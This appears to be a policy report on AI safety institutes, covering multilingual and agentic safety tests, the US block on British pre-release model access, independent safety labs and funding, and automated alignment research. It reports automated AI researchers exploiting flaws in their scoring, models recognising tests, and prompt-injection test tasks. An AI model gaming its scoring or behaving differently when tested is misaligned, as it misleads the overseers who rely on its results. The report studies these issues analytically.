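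Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85% of the time on average and the other's 74%. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, though not on every subject. Safeguards were weaker in English than in some other languages for privacy.

The grading model was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, they disagreed because the grading model accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The tested model explained what the test required and suggested getting legal advice. The grading model passed this answer, but the human grader failed it.

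Both language and location affected the tests. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer involved anything wrong.

The next exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with two unnamed models as agents and two others as judges. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, some tasks were plainly criminal, others had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and others were innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

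The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures do not measure the share of safe behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task, and sometimes if it could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks went wrong in execution. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a pass rate of 46% by about eight percentage points in either direction, so small differences between languages mean little.

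Some institutes ran their own variations. South Korea's institute changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and found no significant effect. It also found that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones, but in one family the larger model did worse on fraud, possibly because the judges mislabelled failures. France's institute used a different model and simplified the judges' instructions, which had asked them to identify the type of task even though the testers already knew it. Its version also recorded whether the tools had worked, which would help separate unsafe agents from incompetent ones.

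The human graders also disagreed with each other. Some forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. The institutes had to discuss whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. The judge models differed from the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

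Two institutes can therefore publish different scores for the same model because of differences in the translation, the simulated tools, the instructions to the judge or what a grader considers harmful. To compare results, they have to agree on all of these beforehand. Singapore and South Korea have since tried this on a narrower subject, accidental data leaks in 12 routine tasks such as onboarding a new employee. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) combines the scenarios and scoring rules that each institute had developed.

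The United States belongs to the network but is not listed as a participant in either of the larger exercises. Testers did not need American help for the language test, because both models were free to download. The network can improve how its members test, but it has no unreleased models to share with them.

### The American block on British access

In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months later AISI had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

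The wider block became public in late September, while British Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations in New York promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. Politico reported that President Trump's administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

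The administration's reason was that it wanted to be sure American models were secure before partners received them, which is a reasonable concern about systems with advanced hacking skills. But the same week, Trump dismissed global regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", so the dispute may also have been about who gets to oversee American companies.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. The timing makes this less certain, because Anthropic made clear when it released the model that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to an AISI letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Bloomberg had also reported the exclusion before the request became known. Either the request was made before the release and reported only later,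 or Anthropic had another reason for the exclusion.

Outsiders cannot say exactly what other access AISI lost. The British government told Parliament in January that it gives no running commentary on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. They said publicly in September that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

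On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change and credited it to talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. According to the Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

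The block ended about three weeks after the first reports of it. In that time, a developer could have released a model with little or no British testing. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan says that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Who can withdraw access

Britain gets access to models through voluntary agreements. The developer can end these, and the US government has shown it can suspend them with a request. In February 2025 Kyle said that Britain would make the agreements mandatory and that he was confident Trump would not oppose this, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. They were still voluntary in October 2026. In May 2026, when an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, Narayan began his answer with existing rules on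 the use of AI and new powers over chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026).

A British law would have strengthened AISI's position against the companies but not necessarily against the US government. If American law forbade a company to share a model that British law required it to share, the company would have to break one of the laws or keep the model out of Britain.

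Some companies have also offered to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and see how staff respond to a bad result, which is hard to do from a government office with a few weeks' access to a finished model. But a chief executive's pledge is easier to abandon than a contract, and the Associated Press points out that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

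Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check whether the developer is complying with the Act or to investigate serious risks to the EU as a whole. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

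| | Voluntary agreement | Embedded evaluators | EU legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage** | Usually before release | Potentially during training | Mainly once the model is on the European market |
| **Purpose** | Testing and joint research | Checking the company's safety practices | Enforcing the Act and investigating serious risks |
| **Who can withdraw it** | The developer, or its home government | The developer | EU lawmakers, by changing the Act |
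| **Cost of refusing** | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation | A fine |

The European power is the most durable of the three because no company can cancel it. But the Commission must be willing to use it against American companies, which the US government may resent, and a developer can avoid it by not selling a model in Europe. It is also a poor basis for open-ended research, because a scientist who wanted to spend a year studying how deception develops during training would struggle to present that as a compliance check.

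The three arrangements could cover each other's gaps. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem early, and a regulator with legal power could demand the records if the company dismissed the evaluators. For this to work, the company would have to agree, when it let the evaluators in, that they were free to speak to the regulator.

### What would limit a larger institute

Ho and colleagues treated access to models as a design problem for an international laboratory. AISI's experience in September shows that a well-funded national institute has the same problem. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, although its budget was several times that of its American counterpart and developers had acknowledged vulnerabilities it found in earlier models.

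The American centre, by contrast, is in the same country as the companies, and it appears to have run its own tests on Mythos days before the government took the model offline. Its small team is widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But Transformer reports that the centre's tests had little influence on that decision, which resulted from a struggle among officials and business leaders close to the president. Neither the government nor the companies have to act on the centre's findings.

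More money would probably help the American centre more than the British one, at least for testing new models. AISI can use its extra £120 million to hire staff and buy computing power, and much of its research can use older or public models. To test the newest systems, a larger institute needs an agreement that the developer's home government also accepts. US membership would help secure that agreement, but a later president could still withdraw it.

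### Closeness to companies and governments

Because AISI depends on developers for models, it runs the same risk of capture as the proposed laboratories. Kyle described AISI's work as rooted in its partnerships with frontier companies. Politico noticed that when he renamed the institute, its website stopped listing "public accountability" as a reason for testing models. In response to suggestions that the institute's focus had narrowed, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it still took seriously the risk of losing control of very advanced systems, but this did not address the concern about accountability.

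Financial ties are growing too. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business support the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI leads, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The October budget package includes £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model access and usage credits. The biosecurity work is separate from AISI, but the government negotiates with the same companies over both. techUK, which represents the technology industry, had asked for more AISI funding, which could mean that companies value good testing or that they do not find AISI very threatening.

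There is no public case of AISI softening a finding to please a developer. Companies' own safety reports include vulnerabilities that AISI found, which is some evidence of its independence, though the companies chose what to include. Government has done clearer damage to independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the American centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on the risks.

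A larger institute could better resist both kinds of pressure if its founding agreement gave its director the right to publish. It could also keep a public list of the models it had requested, when it received them and how long it had to test them. The list would reveal nothing about how the models work, but it would show if a company or government had withheld one.

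## Independent laboratories and pooled funds for AI safety

In June 2026 several researchers left Britain's AISI to help found Resolution, a non-profit laboratory. Resolution and LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio started in Montreal a year earlier, are the closest yet to a large AI safety laboratory outside AI developers and governments. Other sponsors pool smaller sums and divide them among dozens of university teams, and some provide computing power instead of money.

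### LawZero

LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) gives the shares as up to C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C as partners. Its announcement does not specify the funding period or what could reduce the amount.

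Canada and Germany moved quickly, since in February they had only identified LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). A grant to an existing non-profit needs no treaty, but it gives the sponsors no equivalent of CERN's Council, and LawZero is governed by an independent board.

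LawZero wants its main project, Scientist AI, to predict and explain things without pursuing goals of its own. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes two parts of the project. The first tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, which should help the model separate fact from opinion. The second pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

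Scientist AI could be used to guard against harmful actions by other AI systems. In Bengio's design, if an AI agent at a hospital tried to delete old files to free up server space, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause serious harm, and the surrounding software would block the deletion if the estimate was above a set limit. Scientist AI does not share the agent's goal of completing the task, so that goal should not bias its estimate downward.

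The estimate is useful only if Scientist AI understands the plan about as well as the agent does, so LawZero has to keep up with the frontier developers on a small fraction of their budget. Anyone with unrestricted access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and taking it, so LawZero would need to control who uses its best models, much as commercial developers do. LawZero is still developing Scientist AI, and it is too early to judge whether the approach works on powerful agents.

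LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures", according to BetaKit. The Canadian and German governments have since promised it several times its initial funding. The ministers who announced the money cited jobs and technological sovereignty as well as safety. If LawZero's Scientist AI turns out to be safe but of little use to Canadian and German industry, later ministers may want different work in return for the funding.

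### Resolution

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes Resolution's plan as a portfolio of research bets that lack resources elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, one of Resolution's founders, was AISI's chief scientist. Others came from AISI's alignment team or from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. This theory uses geometry to study which of many possible solutions a neural network settles on during training. Irving says Resolution was called Sequent for its first two weeks, until the founders discovered another start-up with that name.

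In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced a $160 million grant to Resolution. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). Resolution gets $108 million as a base, part of which it will pass on to other researchers. The remaining $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. That condition is sensible because the field has few trained people, and a new laboratory given the full $160 million at once might hire whoever was available.

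Resolution wants better grounds for confidence than test results, since models can recognise when they are being tested. A proof holds in every case its assumptions cover. For example, theorists have looked for conditions under which the honest side can always win in debate. Irving helped invent this method, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge.

Resolution is also betting that AI can speed this work up. It thinks frontier models can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check a result than researchers who try to raise a test score. Software can verify a formal proof line by line, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it can't verify that the assumptions describe a real neural network or a real judge, who may get tired or fall for clever rhetoric. A valid proof about an idealised judge may therefore be a poor guide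 to how debate works in practice.

AISI lost its chief scientist and other members of its alignment team to Resolution, so the new laboratory's initial staff were not all additions to the field. Critics of pooling would expect it to move scarce researchers around in this way. The field may still gain if these researchers work faster at Resolution or if AISI replaces them. Resolution pays well above the usual rates at non-profits and universities, but doesn't match the shares that frontier developers offer.

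Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Because Resolution had only one sponsor to convince, it went from the first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, but it is highly vulnerable to a change in that sponsor's priorities. It hopes to add other funders later, and notes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's initial public offering may bring far more philanthropic money into the field. Donors who made their money from a developer's shares would have an interest in what Resolution concluded about that developer. Resolution has existed for only a few months, so there is little research to judge it by.

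### The Alignment Project and other funds

AISI set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to give grants to outside researchers. The fund began with over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's institute joined later, and the total had reached £27 million when the fund announced its first 60 grants. Grants are usually between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and some come with computing resources and expert support.

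UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and whether anyone could act on the results. Its staff helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, which was under 8% of all applicants and about six in ten of those shortlisted.

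The field has an estimated 600 full-time technical researchers, so the number of applications suggests that many scientists elsewhere would work on alignment if someone paid them, although some applicants probably redescribed work they were already doing. Several grants went to people from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training procedure whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict which of many possible solutions training will produce.

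These projects are too new to have produced conclusive results, and few of them need a frontier model. OpenAI, which gave the fund £5.6 million, argues that developers should do the work that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders explore ideas that might matter if today's methods stop working. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that would rather not open its models to outsiders. OpenAI says its money has no influence on which projects the fund chooses.

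Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the fund's sponsors, follows the ARPA model and has its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme aims to let an AI system act only with a mathematical guarantee. To balance an electricity grid, for example, engineers would build a model of the grid and define what counts as a failure. The AI would then have to supply a control plan and a proof that, within that model, the plan keeps the risk of failure below a set limit.

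ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a new organisation to develop specialised AI for this work. It dropped that plan in late 2025 because general-purpose models were improving fast enough to do much of it, and concentrated on the mathematical tools. An ARPA-model agency can change course halfway through a programme much more easily than a treaty organisation could.

Industry has a smaller pool, the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors announced in October 2023 with over $10 million. An independent non-profit administered it until closing in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and other sponsors set up a fund for multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer, which involved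 hundreds of cooperating agents, made such problems seem much less hypothetical.

The same few sponsors support several of these laboratories and funds. Schmidt Sciences supports LawZero, the Alignment Project and the multi-agent fund. Coefficient Giving supports LawZero and Resolution. Both are among the main backers of the research non-profit FAR.AI, which had over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Separate laboratories are a good way to explore research paths in parallel, but less so if two or three foundations decide which paths are promising.

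### Gifts of computing and model credits

Some of the largest recent contributions are computing rather than cash. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for AI safety research in Britain, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. The pledge will support projects led by Oxford University and University College London, among others, on topics such as the safety of AI agents and of models with public weights. British cloud companies will provide the computing, but Nvidia had not settled which ones or on what terms. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, $50 million a year would keep about 2,300 chips running constantly. That is enough for a university to do serious work on public models, but not to train a frontier model. In July Nvidia also gave computing to LawZero, which did not disclose the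 amount.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It has £100 million from the government and £100 million in credits from each of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will provide access to its Gemini models, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

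Credits are worth less to the lab than the equivalent cash, because it can't pay a virologist with them and can spend OpenAI's credits only on OpenAI's services. They may also cost the donor much less than their face value, since a company values credits at the price it charges customers. But the lab gets models from three rival developers, so no single company can stop its work by withdrawing. Credits normally allow the lab to use a model but not to inspect its internals, which is enough for designing vaccines but not for interpretability research.

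### The sums beside commercial spending

| | LawZero | Resolution | Alignment Project | AI Biosecurity Lab | Nvidia's British pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Canada and Germany | Coefficient Giving | Governments, companies and foundations | British government, OpenAI, Anthropic | Nvidia |
| **Sum** | Up to C$300 million | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | £27 million | £100 million, plus £200 million in credits | $250 million in computing |
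| **Period** | Not stated | Not stated | Rounds since 2025 | Not stated | Five years |
| **Legal form** | Non-profit | Non-profit | Fund led by a government institute | Non-profit | Company's gift in kind |
| **Model access** | Builds its own | Pays to use models; no large training runs | None promised; computing for some | Credits, and access to Gemini | None; computing only |
| **Publication rule** | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |

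The lack of publication rules matters most for the Biosecurity Lab, since a method for detecting a dangerous virus may also show how to evade detection. It matters less for the theorists, who will usually want to publish.

Cash funding for LawZero, Resolution, the Alignment Project, ARIA's programme and the AI Safety Fund totals roughly $500 million, if the sponsors pay every conditional part. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year. The safety funding equals about 0.07% of that amount.

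The comparison makes safety research look smaller than it is because it leaves out developers' own safety teams, government institutes and gifts in kind. Most of the $725 billion will pay for data centres that serve customers, and theoretical safety research, such as a proof about debate, needs far less money than a data centre. But the comparison also overstates safety funding relative to investment, because it sets several years of safety funding against one year of investment. It also counts some money twice, since ARIA helps fund the Alignment Project, which gave one of its first grants to LawZero.

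### When AI systems do the research

So far, when there have been too few trained researchers to hire, extra money from sponsors has mostly raised salaries. If AI systems can propose experiments, run them and analyse the results, sponsors can buy more research by buying computing power. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, an AI developer.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

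PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student reaches 75% but could reach 80% with ideal training, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem almost entirely on their own, with a shared forum and a server that scored their attempts. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that they reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, while human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven. The 800 hours of automated work cost $18,000, or less than $23 an hour.

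However, The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring in ways its researchers had not anticipated.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second, broader experiment in August. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. Claude had to find training methods and data that improved a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability. The researchers then checked the best methods on benchmarks they had held back.

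Claude found improvements for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the best methods also worked on the withheld benchmarks, in simulated hostile conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had practised on. On deception, Claude closed 85% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, while human researchers closed 20%.

This is a much stronger result than April's, because the methods carried over to new tests and larger models. But Claude reached this result through repeated testing, so its lead over the humans may reflect more attempts as well as better ideas. Researchers also already knew how to measure these failures. A method that works on a model 4.7 times larger may still fail on one that can detect when researchers are testing it.

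Like parallel research paths, repeated testing also produces more false successes, and a withheld test removes only some of them. If an automated researcher tries 200 worthless methods and each has a 5% chance of passing the main test, about ten will pass. If a withheld test has the same error rate and is independent of the first, the chance that at least one worthless method passes both is still 39%. The chance is higher if the two tests tend to miss the same flaws.

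Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and trying out ideas to designing evaluations. A sponsor could run that experiment twenty times for one researcher's annual salary of $360,000, but only on questions that a computer can score. There is no agreed score, for example, for whether a model would stay honest if it were sure nobody was watching.

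In research on failures that benchmarks can measure, computing power and access to models probably already matter more than headcount. That favours developers, who can use unreleased models to do research and apply the results to their newest systems, but Resolution has to pay for much of its automated reasoning. A laboratory that relies on commercial models depends on developers for its automated research as well as for the systems it wants to make safe, and a price rise or a new restriction could suddenly slow its work. Founders of a large institute should therefore negotiate for the use of developers' best research agents, as well as for the right to test their models.

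People are still needed to choose the questions, design the tests and decide whether to believe the results. Deciding what to believe is harder when the researcher is an AI system that may have the faults it is looking for. Resolution's preference for theory partly addresses this problem, since nobody has to trust the author of a proof that software has checked. Even so, part of its grant depends on hiring, so Coefficient Giving evidently does not expect computing to replace people soon.
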